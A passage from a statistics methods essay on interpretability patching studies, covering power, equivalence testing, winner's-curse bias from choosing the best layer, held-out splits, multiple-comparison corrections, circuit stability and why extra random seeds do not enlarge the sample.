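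*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a similar example for two language classifiers that differ by two points. With 500 test items, power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is close to 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

Small pilot studies often overestimate effects, because researchers follow up the effects that looked largest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first found that harmful fine-tuning reduced one kind of good behavior by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30, but the drop was 12 points on newly written questions. Tai also reports that the clean patch's lead over noise on the Llama3 few-shot problems was smaller with 100 problems than in a pilot with 30. A single comparison like these could be due to chance,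 but a planned sample size should allow for a true effect smaller than the pilot's. If a pilot shows 20 points and the true effect is 12, a study designed to detect 20 will probably miss it.

### A non-significant difference does not show equality

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used "no effect", and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant test. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* also cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed it after a non-significant test for a difference.

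In Tai's source audit on 50 MATH-500 problems, the clean patch recovered 28% and the cross-layer patch 22%. The difference of 6 points has an interval from −10 to +22, so it is not significant. On 100 GSM8K problems, the same model and wrapper gave a significant difference of 15 points. The MATH-500 interval includes 15 points, so it would be a mistake to conclude from that result that the layer doesn't matter.

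Reporting the smallest detectable difference next to a null result makes the result less likely to be misread. Kaplan reports this difference for each comparison. For a set of 35 harmful requests, for example, the smallest detectable change ranged from 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

### Testing for equivalence

No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can rule out large differences. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin M, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests two hypotheses:

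- The true difference is −M or lower.
- The true difference is M or higher.

A researcher who rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level concludes that the true difference lies between −M and M. Each test can use the full 5% because the true difference cannot be below −M and above M at once. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. For paired yes-or-no results, Tango's interval works well, with 1.645 in place of 1.96.

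An ordinary test checks whether a difference is nonzero, and an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than a chosen margin, so their results can combine in four ways. Tai's audits include all four combinations if we use the 25-point margin and the published 95% intervals, which are slightly stricter than the 90% intervals usually used for equivalence tests.

| Comparison | 95% interval (points) | Different from zero? | Within 25 points? |
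|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 puzzle, clean minus noise | −6.7 to +12.0 | No | Yes |
| Llama3 few-shot, clean minus cross-layer | +47 to +68 | Yes | No |
| Llama3 puzzle, clean minus zero | +3 to +25 | Yes | Just |
| Qwen few-shot, clean minus noise | −18.2 to +27.3 | No | No |

The last row is undetermined. The study had too few problems either to find a difference or to rule out a large one.

### The smallest margin that 30 or 100 problems can support

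Suppose two patches have the same true recovery rate. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed difference. It fits inside the margin only if the observed difference is closer to zero than M minus 1.645 standard errors. The observed difference falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, so for 80% power the margin must be at least

M = (1.645 + 1.28) × √(ψ/n)

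| Problems | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.9 points | 33.8 points |
| 100 | 13.1 points | 18.5 points |

These margins are for planning a study. If the observed difference happens to be near zero, the study can support a smaller margin, but with 40% discordance even an observed difference of zero has a 90% interval of ±19 percentage points with 30 problems and ±10 points with 100. A study of 30 problems is therefore of little use for showing that two patches are equivalent.

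Narrower margins need many more problems. At 40% discordance, 55 problems are enough for a margin of 25 points, but a margin of 10 points takes 343 and a margin of 5 points takes about 1,370. The numbers are higher still if the patches differ slightly, because the expected estimate is then closer to the margin.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied equivalence testing to claims that compressing a model leaves its accuracy almost unchanged. None of the 16 eligible claims it audited had stated a margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but 17.7% of the paired results were discordant, meaning one version was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that testing for equivalence within two points would take 2,730 problems.

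The figure of 2,730 problems is too low for the stated 80% power. Singh uses 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28, which would be right if only one of the two tests had to succeed. The observed difference lies within 0.84 standard errors of zero only 60% of the time, so 2,730 problems would give 60% power. Lakens's version of the formula gives about 3,780 problems.

### The clean activation against noise in Llama3

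On the 100 Llama3 puzzle problems, the clean patch's recovery rate was 2.7 points higher than the average for noise over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −6.7 to +12.0. This interval lies well inside the 25-point margin that Tai had fixed before the audit.

Tai labels this result "identity-light", meaning the audit found no large advantage for the same problem's activation over noise. The label depends only on the upper limit, so a patch that did far worse than noise would also receive it. Here the lower limit is also inside the margin, so the result passes a two-sided equivalence test.

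Tai also shows how the overall label changes with the margin. The label depends on the upper limits of two comparisons, which are 12.0 points for clean minus noise and 25.0 points for clean minus zero.

| Margin | Clean minus noise | Clean minus zero | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Exceeds margin | Exceeds margin | Unresolved |
| 15 points | Within margin | Exceeds margin | Identity-light |
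| 20 points | Within margin | Exceeds margin | Identity-light |
| 25 points | Within margin | Touches margin | Magnitude-sensitive |
| 30 points | Within margin | Within margin | Loose source-invariance |

The same data receive four different labels as the margin goes from 10 to 30 points, but the finding about noise holds for any margin of 12 points or more. At the usual 90% level, the upper limit would be about 10.5 points.

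### Is 25 points a reasonable margin?

If the clean activation's recovery rate is 45%, noise would count as equivalent under a 25-point margin even if its true recovery rate were only 20%. Few readers would call that no difference, because the clean activation would restore more than twice as many answers as noise.

The comparison with the zero patch shows the same problem in real data. The clean patch beat the zero patch by 14 points, 45% to 31%, and the interval for the difference excludes zero but barely fits inside the 25-point margin. Tai avoids calling the two sources equivalent by giving the comparison a separate label, "moderate magnitude", which requires only that the lower limit be above zero.

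*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* gives a rule for choosing the margin in trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as a standard one. The margin should be smaller than the lower 95% limit of the standard drug's benefit over placebo. Otherwise, a drug no better than placebo could pass.

For patching, whether a 25-point margin is acceptable depends on what counts as the placebo. If the placebo is no patch, the clean patch's benefit is 45 points with a lower Wilson limit of 35.6, so the margin is acceptable. But the unpatched rate is zero by selection, which makes this comparison too lenient. If the placebo is the zero patch, the lower limit of the benefit is 3 points, and the margin would have to be smaller than that. Testing such a margin would take about 3,800 qualifying problems or more at 40% discordance.

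Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. For 100 problems with 40% discordance, that margin would be about 18 points, somewhat stricter than Tai's choice. This is practical, but it lets the least informative studies use the widest margins. With 30 problems, a difference of up to 34 points would count as "equivalent".

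A 25-point margin is therefore too wide to mean "no difference" at these recovery rates, though it can support the weaker claim that the clean activation does not have a very large advantage. Fixing the margin in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting it to suit the result but does not make the chosen value meaningful. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) point out in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a margin that is too small reduces power, and one that is too large makes the claim of equivalence meaningless.

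### Reporting the limit instead of a label

Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers can rarely justify a particular margin. They recommend reporting the smallest margin that the data support at a confidence level chosen beforehand. For Tai's comparison with noise, that margin is 12 points at the published level. Kaplan reports null results in much the same way, giving the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval.

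Campbell and Gustafson object that this lacks the formal standing of an equivalence test, because the margin is derived from the data and so the data always pass it. A critic in 2003 objected that an identical repeat of the study would pass the same margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the limit is still a valid upper bound on the true difference and is more useful for making decisions, since the harm from being wrong usually grows with the difference rather than jumping at one fixed point.

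Their reply is convincing for patching studies, where nobody has established how large a difference matters. "The clean activation's advantage over noise is probably below 12 points" is more informative than "identity-light at 25 points", and readers can apply their own margin to it. The confidence level still has to be fixed before looking at the results. Koobs and Koning show that choosing it afterwards breaks the ordinary guarantee, and they develop a different kind of statistic, the e-value, for researchers who want to choose the level at that point.

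### Tai's sample-size bound

Tai also derives a number of problems that is enough to tell which side of the margin a true difference lies on. Write Δ for the distance between the true difference and the margin. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed difference is off by more than Δ with probability at most 2e^(−nΔ²/2). Setting this equal to the allowed error α and solving for n gives

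n ≥ 2 ln(2/α) / Δ²

Tai applies the bound to two audits of 100 problems, with α = 0.15. For the Llama3 puzzle problems, the observed lead is 2.7 points, about 22 points below the 25-point margin. For the Llama3 few-shot problems, the lead is 18 points, measured with one seed, which is 7 points below the margin.

- Separation of 22 points: 2 × 2.59 / 0.0484 = about 107 problems
- Separation of 7 points: 2 × 2.59 / 0.0049 = about 1,057 problems

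The caption to Tai's plot of the bound is wrong about both cases. It describes 100 problems as "well above" the curve in the first and near it in the second. In the first case 100 is slightly below the requirement, even with the unrounded separation of 22.3 points, which gives 104. In the second it is less than a tenth of the requirement. Tai also divides the 0.15 among three comparisons, and at 0.05 each the bound rises to about 152 and 1,506 problems.

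This does not undermine the puzzle result, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, whereas most problems in these audits gave ties. With the same criterion at α = 0.15 and the variability that Tai's intervals imply, a normal approximation gives about 10 problems for the first case and 113 for the second.

Tai pairs this upper bound with a lower bound on the number of problems that any method would need. Both grow in proportion to 1/Δ², which Tai describes as matching rates, but with the plotted settings they differ by a factor of about 170. For a separation of 7 points, the necessary number is somewhere between 7 and 1,057, a range too wide for planning a study.

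The ordinary power calculation is more useful. If the true advantage on the few-shot problems is 18 points, a study using Tai's 95% intervals would need about 430 problems to have 80% power to show that it is below 25. The audit of 100 problems was large enough to show that the clean patch beat that draw of noise, but too small to show whether its advantage was above or below the 25-point margin.

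## What happens to the recovery rate when the best layer is chosen from the same data?

Power calculations assume that the researcher has already fixed the patch site, but researchers often choose it by trying many layers and keeping the one with the highest recovery rate. That rate is likely to be too high because a layer can come first partly through luck on the problems in the sample, an effect known as the winner's curse.

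### Fifteen layers with the same true rate

Suppose a patch has a true recovery rate of 40% at each of 15 layers, and a researcher tests all 15 on 30 problems. Each layer recovers 12 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the layers' results were independent, the highest of the 15 counts would average 16.7, a recovery rate of 56%. The researcher would therefore overestimate the best layer's recovery rate by an average of 16 points.

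The excess is roughly

excess ≈ 1.74 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − ρ)

The first factor, 1.74, is the average of the largest of 15 independent standard normal draws. The correlation ρ is between two layers' results on the same problems. Every layer is tested on the same problems, so an easy set raises all the counts together and doesn't favor any one layer. With ρ = 0.5, the excess falls to 11 points and the best layer averages 51%.

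A wider search makes the excess larger. If the researcher also picked the best of five patch lengths, there would be 75 candidates. The best would average 62% if all the candidates were independent, but the real figure would be lower because different patch lengths at one layer probably give similar results.

The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many problems. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same effect in language-model leaderboards, where the top model corresponds to the best layer. Across 14 benchmarks, the two with only 50 tasks had the largest estimated excesses, 3.1 and 3.9 points. The estimate for a benchmark with 500 tasks was 0.9 points.

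An ordinary Wilson interval does not account for choosing the best layer from the same data. In the example with 15 independent layers, the best layer recovers 18 or more problems in 28% of sweeps, and its Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true rate of 40%. For a single layer fixed in advance, this happens only 2% of the time.

### From 60% to 47%

In Tai's sweep of 15 Qwen layers with the puzzle wrapper, layer 26 was best. The clean patch there recovered 18 of 30 problems (60%), with an ordinary Wilson interval of 42.3% to 75.4%. The rerun with the site frozen recovered 47 of 100 (47%), with an interval of 37.5% to 56.7%.

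In the worst case, selection could explain the whole 13-point drop. If all 15 layers had a true rate of 47% and gave independent results, the best layer's measured rate would exceed its true rate by 16 points on average. But the best and worst layers differed by 57 points, so only the few near the top had a realistic chance of coming first. With three equally good contenders, the average excess would be about 8 points if their results were independent, and 5 points if the correlation between them was 0.5.

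Sampling error could also explain the whole drop. Even without any selection, samples of 30 and 100 problems with the same true rate differ by 13 points or more about 21% of the time. Newcombe's interval for the drop between two separate samples runs from −7 to +31 points. If there were about three contenders, selection would account for roughly half the drop, but these data can't separate selection from sampling error.

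The 47% may include some selection bias. Tai states that the audit problems did not overlap with the sweep problems, but does not say whether the rerun problems did. If the rerun included all 30 sweep problems and their results did not change, there were 29 recoveries among the other 70 problems, or 41%, which is close to the 40% in the audit.

Selection bias inflates the recovery rate on average, so a particular rate need not fall in a rerun. For Llama3 with the puzzle wrapper, the clean patch recovered 40% in the initial experiments and 39% in the rerun.

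Tai also repeated the Qwen puzzle sweep at higher numerical precision, since the main experiments compressed the model's weights to four bits. The best layer moved from 26 to 20, and recovery at layer 26 fell from 60% to 30%. The change in precision may have contributed to these differences, but a result this sensitive is weak evidence that layer 26 is special.

### Separate problems for choosing and testing

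The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of problems and measure its recovery rate on another.

1. Divide the qualifying problems at random before looking at any patched results.
2. Run the sweep on the first set and choose a layer.
3. Write down the layer, token positions and scoring rule.
4. Run the patch at that site on the second set, and report the recovery rate with its Wilson interval.

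A layer's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second rate has no selection bias.

Splitting 30 problems into 15 for choosing the layer and 15 for testing it widens the interval at a recovery rate of 50% from about ±17 points to about ±23. The choice of layer also becomes less reliable. If there are two candidate layers with true rates of 50% and 35%, the better one is chosen about 88% of the time with 30 problems but 80% with 15, assuming independent results. When more problems qualify, it is better to use about 30 for the sweep and test the chosen layer on new ones, as Tai did for the audit.

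The test set can also come from a different benchmark. You et al. scanned eight layers at three token positions on one set of multiple-choice questions, then tested the chosen sites on science questions from another set. A site that passes such a test is less likely to depend on quirks of one benchmark.

Every choice about where to patch has to be made on different cases from those used for evaluation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* describes a scan of six layers and 24 token positions on 33 cases and 33 matched controls. In one follow-up test, the researchers chose candidate layers using other cases, but then took the best layer and position within each case they evaluated. Each score was therefore still a maximum and could be too high. In a stricter test, they avoided this by also choosing the exact layer and position on other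 cases.

### Repeated half-splits

The result of a single split depends on which problems happen to fall in each half. Repeating the split can reduce this dependence.

1. Divide the problems into two random halves.
2. Choose the best layer, or group of layers, on one half.
3. Score that choice on the other half.
4. Repeat many times and average the held-out scores.

This needs no extra patched runs, because the sweep already has a result for every problem at every layer. Wang used 200 such splits to check a choice of site, layer and positions.

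Tai split the problems in half 5,000 times and each time selected a band of layers instead of a single layer. The band contained every layer with at least 30% recovery on the first half. Tai then compared recovery inside and outside the band on the second half. The table gives results for patches at the first generated token.

| Model and wrapper | Problems | Average held-out gap | Interval across splits | Best layer agrees |
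|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, few-shot | 30 | 45.1 points | 30.2 to 60.3 | 0% |
| Qwen, puzzle | 30 | 32.6 points | 19.3 to 43.3 | 33.3% |
| Llama3, puzzle | 30 | 17.7 points | 4.0 to 34.6 | 49.3% |
| Qwen, few-shot | 19 | 5.5 points | −9.2 to 20.0 | 51.7% |

In the three larger cohorts, the chosen bands of layers did clearly better on held-out problems, but the two halves of the data gave the same best single layer less than half the time. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a claim about a region of the network than for one about a single layer.

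The 0% for Llama3 looks worse than chance, possibly because the top layers are nearly tied. Suppose two layers each recover 20 of the 30 problems. If the first layer leads 11 to 9 on one half of the problems, it must trail 9 to 11 on the other. Layers with equal totals always swap places like this unless they also tie within each half. Two fresh samples don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they would agree on the winner about half the time.

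All 5,000 splits reuse the same 30 problems, so they don't count as 5,000 replications. Any two random halves share seven or eight problems on average. If these 30 problems happen to favor late layers, nearly every split will too. Extra splits reduce only the randomness that comes from splitting. Tai therefore describes the intervals as variability within this dataset, and they don't show how much the gap would change with new problems.

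Choosing the best component on half the data and measuring it on the other half can show how much a search has inflated a result. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,024 attention heads, small components within a model's layers, for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched real survey answers. For the strongest pair of attributes, age and political party, the best head's correlation with the survey data was 0.74, but held-out estimates were 0.59 to 0.63. For the weakest pair, race and religion, the correlation fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and no head ranked first in more than 22 of 200 splits.

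### Estimating the excess with a bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's excess from the full dataset and subtract it. Their method draws resamples smaller than the original sample, because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when the top candidates are nearly tied. With their default setting, each resample in a study of 30 problems would contain 21 problems.

1. Draw 21 of the 30 problems with replacement, keeping all the layers' results for each problem together.
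2. Find the best layer in the resample, and subtract its recovery rate on all 30 problems from its rate in the resample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(21/30), or 0.84, to allow for the smaller resamples.
5. Subtract the result from the best layer's observed rate.

In simulated leaderboards with known true scores, this correction reduced the average overestimate of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single estimate fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction reduces bias but not ordinary sampling noise.

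The mathematical justification applies when the sample is large and the resamples are much smaller, and drawing 21 of 30 problems meets neither condition. Xu and colleagues warn that the method can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports simulations in which small samples and near-ties produced the worst winner's curse and also caused some bootstrap corrections to overshoot. When one candidate was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate, because splitting the data or correcting the estimate added noise. For a patching study with 30 problems, the bootstrap correction is a useful check, but it can't replace a test on new problems.

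### A permutation test of the largest effect

We can use a permutation test to check whether the best layer stands out more than we would expect if all layers were equal and we picked the one with the highest score. Tai's version uses the gap between the best and worst layers.

1. Calculate the gap in the real data.
2. For each problem, shuffle the results among the layers. A problem recovered at five layers still has five recoveries, but at random layers.
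3. Find the new best and worst layers and calculate their gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

The best layer is chosen again for each shuffled dataset, so the comparison accounts for that choice. The Qwen puzzle gap of 57 points gave a p-value below 0.001. For Qwen with the few-shot wrapper, a gap of 32 points on 19 problems gave a p-value of 0.14, so a gap that large could easily arise even if the layers were equal.

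The test uses all 30 problems and needs no new patched runs, but it requires stronger evidence than a test of one layer. The 15-layer example shows roughly how much stronger. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a layer fixed in advance needs 17 recoveries out of 30 to be significantly above 40%, while the best of 15 independent layers needs 20.

Robbani patched each of 32 layers in turn with activations from a prompt about another demographic group, and measured whether the model's answers moved toward that group's survey answers. The study had 12 pairs of groups for each combination of attributes. For race and political ideology, layer 11 had the largest effect. A test that accounted for choosing the best of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.066. Robbani had already singled out layer 11 in an earlier analysis, and a test of that layer alone gave 0.0020. The data and the effect were the same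 in both tests, so the p-values differ only because the first test accounted for the search.

A researcher who finds a significant gap with a permutation test still needs held-out problems or a wider interval to say how well the chosen layer works, because the test does not correct the recovery rate.

### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and Tai ran the permutation test at five patch lengths. For Qwen with the few-shot wrapper, patching the first four generated tokens gave the best result, with a p-value of 0.031. The correction raised this to 0.156, and Tai treats the result as exploratory.

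The correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, no matter how the tests are related. But it doesn't account for overlap between the tests, so it is stricter than necessary when neighboring layers give similar results.

At n = 30, correcting for the number of layers tested makes significance considerably harder to reach. Suppose a researcher compares the clean patch with noise at each of 15 layers. With a Bonferroni correction, each p-value must be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The exact McNemar test needs at least ten discordant pairs to reach that threshold, even if all of them favor the same patch, compared with six for a single comparison at 0.05.

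A Bonferroni correction can also widen the Wilson interval so that it remains valid for whichever layer the researcher picks. With 15 layers, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.67%, so 2.94 replaces 1.96 in the formula. For 18 recoveries in 30 problems, the interval becomes 34.5% to 81.0%, which now includes the 40% that Tai found in the audit. Splitting the problems would give an interval about as wide, since 9 recoveries in 15 held-out problems give 35.7% to 80.2%. The split would also give an unbiased estimate, whereas the 60% from all 30 problems is still inflated by the choice of the best layer.

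The Holm correction, which You and colleagues used, gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but can detect more real effects, because it multiplies only the smallest p-value by the full number of tests. If a later corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match.

Suppose comparisons of the clean patch with noise, zeros and another layer give p-values of 0.016, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni adjusts them to 0.048, 0.060 and 0.120, so only the first is significant at the 0.05 level. Holm adjusts all three to 0.048, so all three are significant. Researchers therefore have no reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values, although it is simpler for intervals. Holm has no advantage if only the smallest p-value matters, because both methods multiply it by the number of comparisons.

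Both corrections must count every test that could have become the headline result. A study that tries 15 layers and five patch lengths has 75 tests, even if it reports only one layer.

### Choosing a whole circuit

Some researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together seem responsible for a behavior. They score each connection on a sample of inputs and keep the most important ones. The small language model GPT-2 has 32,491 candidate connections, so this search is much larger than a layer sweep. Small changes in the scores can move many connections in or out of the circuit.

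Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the inputs change. For each of eight combinations of model and task, they made 100 new datasets by resampling the inputs with replacement, and used each dataset to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 25 connections each that share 18 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56.

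The average index was 0.561, and individual combinations averaged from 0.33 to 1.00. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of their eight combinations reached 0.8. They describe the threshold as tentative and say the field needs to discuss it further.

The results cover one family of fast approximate search methods and three simple language tasks, with exact effects calculated only for GPT-2. The index also counts every connection equally, so a circuit can look unstable even when only its peripheral connections vary. A low index doesn't prove that there is no single correct circuit, since part of the variation may come from small samples or approximation error.

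Two later papers support some of these cautions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a different search method, CEAP, produced more consistent circuits across samples of 1,000 inputs and reproduced the model's behavior at least as accurately. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that, in vision models, overlap between repeated searches rose steadily with the number of inputs.

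The evidence is mixed on whether circuits with different connections also work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with only 0.37 overlap that produced equivalent outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible analysis choices and found almost no functional agreement beyond chance, although circuits of a fixed size were more stable than random ones. Low overlap is therefore a good reason not to trust the exact list of connections, but researchers need to test the circuits on the same inputs to find out whether they behave differently.

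## What does a random seed vary, and do more seeds make the sample larger?

Rerunning a patching study with three random seeds triples the number of patched runs but adds no new problems. The reruns vary only the parts of the experiment that the seed controls, so what they can show depends on those parts.

### What a seed can control

| What the seed changes | What repeating it tests |
|---|---|
| The noise used as a random source | Whether the control's recovery rate depends on one draw of noise |
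| Sampled decoding | Whether a patch works reliably on the same problems when the model's wording varies |
| The choice of problems | Whether the recovery rate holds for other qualifying problems |
| The training of a probe or sparse autoencoder | Whether the patched direction or feature depends on one training run |
| The training of the model | Whether the finding holds for other networks trained the same way |

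Researchers can use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to patch one direction or feature instead of a whole activation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a second seed may produce a different direction or a different list of features. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to check whether activations at the end of a poem's first line already contain the rhyme for the second. Their intervals for probe accuracy are based on the 200 poems in the test set, so they leave out any variation between training runs.

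A search method can have its own seed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 1,000 random deletion masks to find circuits in image classifiers. The researchers ran the search 40 times on each of 100 image classes, and the average Jaccard index between runs on the same class was 0.973, so the search is highly repeatable. Running it with more seeds would not show whether a retrained network contains the same circuit.

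Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't make a single answer more informative. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With sampling, the variance of one answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. With greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly if its chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions. Averaging over repeated samples could have removed two thirds of the variance, but repeating a greedy run doesn't reduce it.

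### Three seeds on 22 problems

Tai ran the Qwen few-shot audit with three seeds. In every run, the clean patch recovered 10 of the 22 problems, the zero patch 9 and the cross-layer patch 3. The patch sources are not random, so each rerun repeated the same calculation. The published range across seeds for the clean patch is 45.5% to 45.5%, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of a very stable effect.

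Only the random source's count changed between seeds, ranging from 8 to 11. Tai does not report the middle count, but the clean patch's average lead of 3.0 points implies that it was 9. The clean patch therefore beat noise by two problems with one seed and by one problem with another, and lost by one problem with the third.

Running more seeds tested only the control. It showed that the ranking of the two sources can depend on which noise is drawn. It gave no new information about the clean patch's true recovery rate, so the Wilson interval of 26.9% to 65.3% is as wide as it was with one seed.

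The spread between seeds doesn't show that some noise vectors are generally better than others. The counts 8, 9 and 11 have a standard deviation of 1.5 problems, which is less than the 2.3 we would expect if each of the 22 problems had an independent 42% chance of recovery with each new seed.

### Problems, seeds and their interaction

Suppose a researcher tries the same m noise vectors on each of n problems and averages all the results. The variance of that average has three parts:

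Var = V_P/n + V_S/m + V_I/(nm)

- V_P is the variance between problems. Some are easy to recover with almost any noise and others are not.
- V_S is the variance between seeds. Some noise vectors may work better than others across all problems.
- V_I is the interaction, which covers vectors that work on some problems and fail on others.

For yes-or-no results with an overall recovery rate of p, the three add up to p(1 − p). Adding seeds shrinks the second and third parts but leaves V_P/n unchanged.

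The table gives the standard error of the average, in percentage points, for a recovery rate of 50% with V_P = 0.15, V_S = 0.0025 and V_I = 0.0975. These values are illustrative, because estimating the real ones requires each problem's result with each seed, and Tai reports only totals.

| Seeds | 22 problems | 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

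With 22 problems, the standard error can't fall below √(0.15/22), or 8.3 points, however many seeds are run. A hundred seeds on 22 problems take 2,200 patched runs and still give a less precise rate than one seed on 100 problems, which takes 100 runs. For the clean patch, V_S and V_I are both zero, so more seeds add no precision.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly divides the variance of benchmark scores into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the model's changing answers. If two models always give the same answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52, rerunning them would reproduce the two-point gap exactly. But another 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points, so the gap is no evidence that one model is better. Wang accepts reruns alone as a measure of noise only when the goal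 is to measure performance on those particular questions, as in a driving test with a published question list. A patching study usually makes a claim about a wider population of problems, so reruns alone would miss the noise from the choice of problems.

More runs can still help. In most of Wang's comparisons between language models, variation in a model's answers to the same question added more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, averaging repeated answers lowered the smallest significant difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. More runs help less in a patching study with greedy decoding, because only the random source varies between runs.

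### One noise vector or a fresh one for each problem

The formula above assumes that all problems share the same noise vectors. A researcher can also draw a fresh vector for every problem, and which of these happens often depends on where the code sets the seed. Setting it once before the loop over problems gives fresh vectors, and resetting it inside the loop gives every problem the same one.

With fresh vectors, lucky and unlucky draws average out across problems, and the variance becomes

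Var = V_P/n + (V_S + V_I)/(nm)

In the example with 100 problems and one seed, the standard error is 5.0 points with fresh vectors and 7.1 with a shared one. With fresh vectors and a single seed, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the ordinary Wilson interval is valid. With a single shared vector, adding problems does not reduce V_S, so even 10,000 problems would leave a standard error of five points. The study would have measured the effect of one vector very precisely but learned little about noise in general.

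Tai does not state which kind of noise the audits used. The Qwen puzzle result of 42% for noise comes from a single seed, so if all problems shared one vector, the result applies only to that vector.

An experiment on introspection shows how much sharing directions between trials can matter. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to a model's activations at one of ten token positions and asked the model to name the position. As a control, they added random directions instead of meaningful ones. For each of three seeds, they drew 200 directions and used each direction in 300 trials, making 60,000 trials per seed. Llama-3.1-8B named the right position in 6.21%, 6.76% and 7.17% of trials for the three seeds.

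These rates have a standard deviation of 0.48 points, whereas 60,000 independent trials would give 0.10. The seeds differed only in their directions, so the extra spread comes from reusing each direction 300 times. By this rough estimate, the 60,000 trials gave as much information about random directions as 2,700 independent ones. But for Qwen3-4B, the three rates were 0.86%, 0.86% and 0.80%, a spread no larger than independent trials would produce.

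### Why 300 runs are not 300 observations

Tai's Llama3 puzzle audit used 100 problems and three seeds. The clean patch recovered 45 problems. Counting each seed separately would give 135 recoveries in 300 runs and shrink the Wilson interval from 35.6–54.8% to 39.5–50.7%. The narrower interval is unjustified because the other 200 runs duplicate the first 100.

Counting copies of the same results as new data distorts significance tests even more. The clean patch probably beat the cross-layer patch on all 7 discordant Qwen few-shot problems, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.016. Pooling three identical runs would turn this into 21 out of 21 and lower the p-value to about one in a million.

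This mistake is called pseudo-replication. For a random source the extra runs are not exact copies, so they add some information. The standard measure of how much is the design effect, the factor by which the true variance exceeds the one calculated from independent observations:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same problem. If ρ is 0.6, three seeds give a design effect of 2.2, and 300 runs are equivalent to about 136 independent observations. If ρ is 1, as for the clean patch, they are equivalent to 100. The formula assumes that runs on different problems are independent, so sharing a noise vector across all problems makes the effective sample size smaller than the formula gives.

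In *ROM*, a study of models that keep reasoning after they have found the answer, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) handled repeated runs correctly by using a bootstrap that resampled whole problems. Their main table includes a competition benchmark with 30 problems, each answered ten times. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 27.0%, with a 95% interval of ±14.3 points. Treating the 300 answers as independent would have given about ±5.0 points. A single answer to each problem would have given about ±15.9 points, so the other nine answers reduced the margin of error by only about 1.6 points.

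A study can have many samples but few prompts. Ma and Rui patched activations between poems with different rhymes and checked whether the second line switched to the new rhyme. In one comparison with control patches, the peak success rates were 96% for Gemma-3-27B and 90% for Qwen3-32B, each from 100 completions of a single prompt, in which the word "fright" changes to "fear". The Wilson interval for 90 out of 100 is 82.6% to 94.5%, but it reflects only the random variation among completions of that prompt. When Ma and Rui averaged over five pairs of prompts, Qwen3-32B's peak was 74%, well below the interval.

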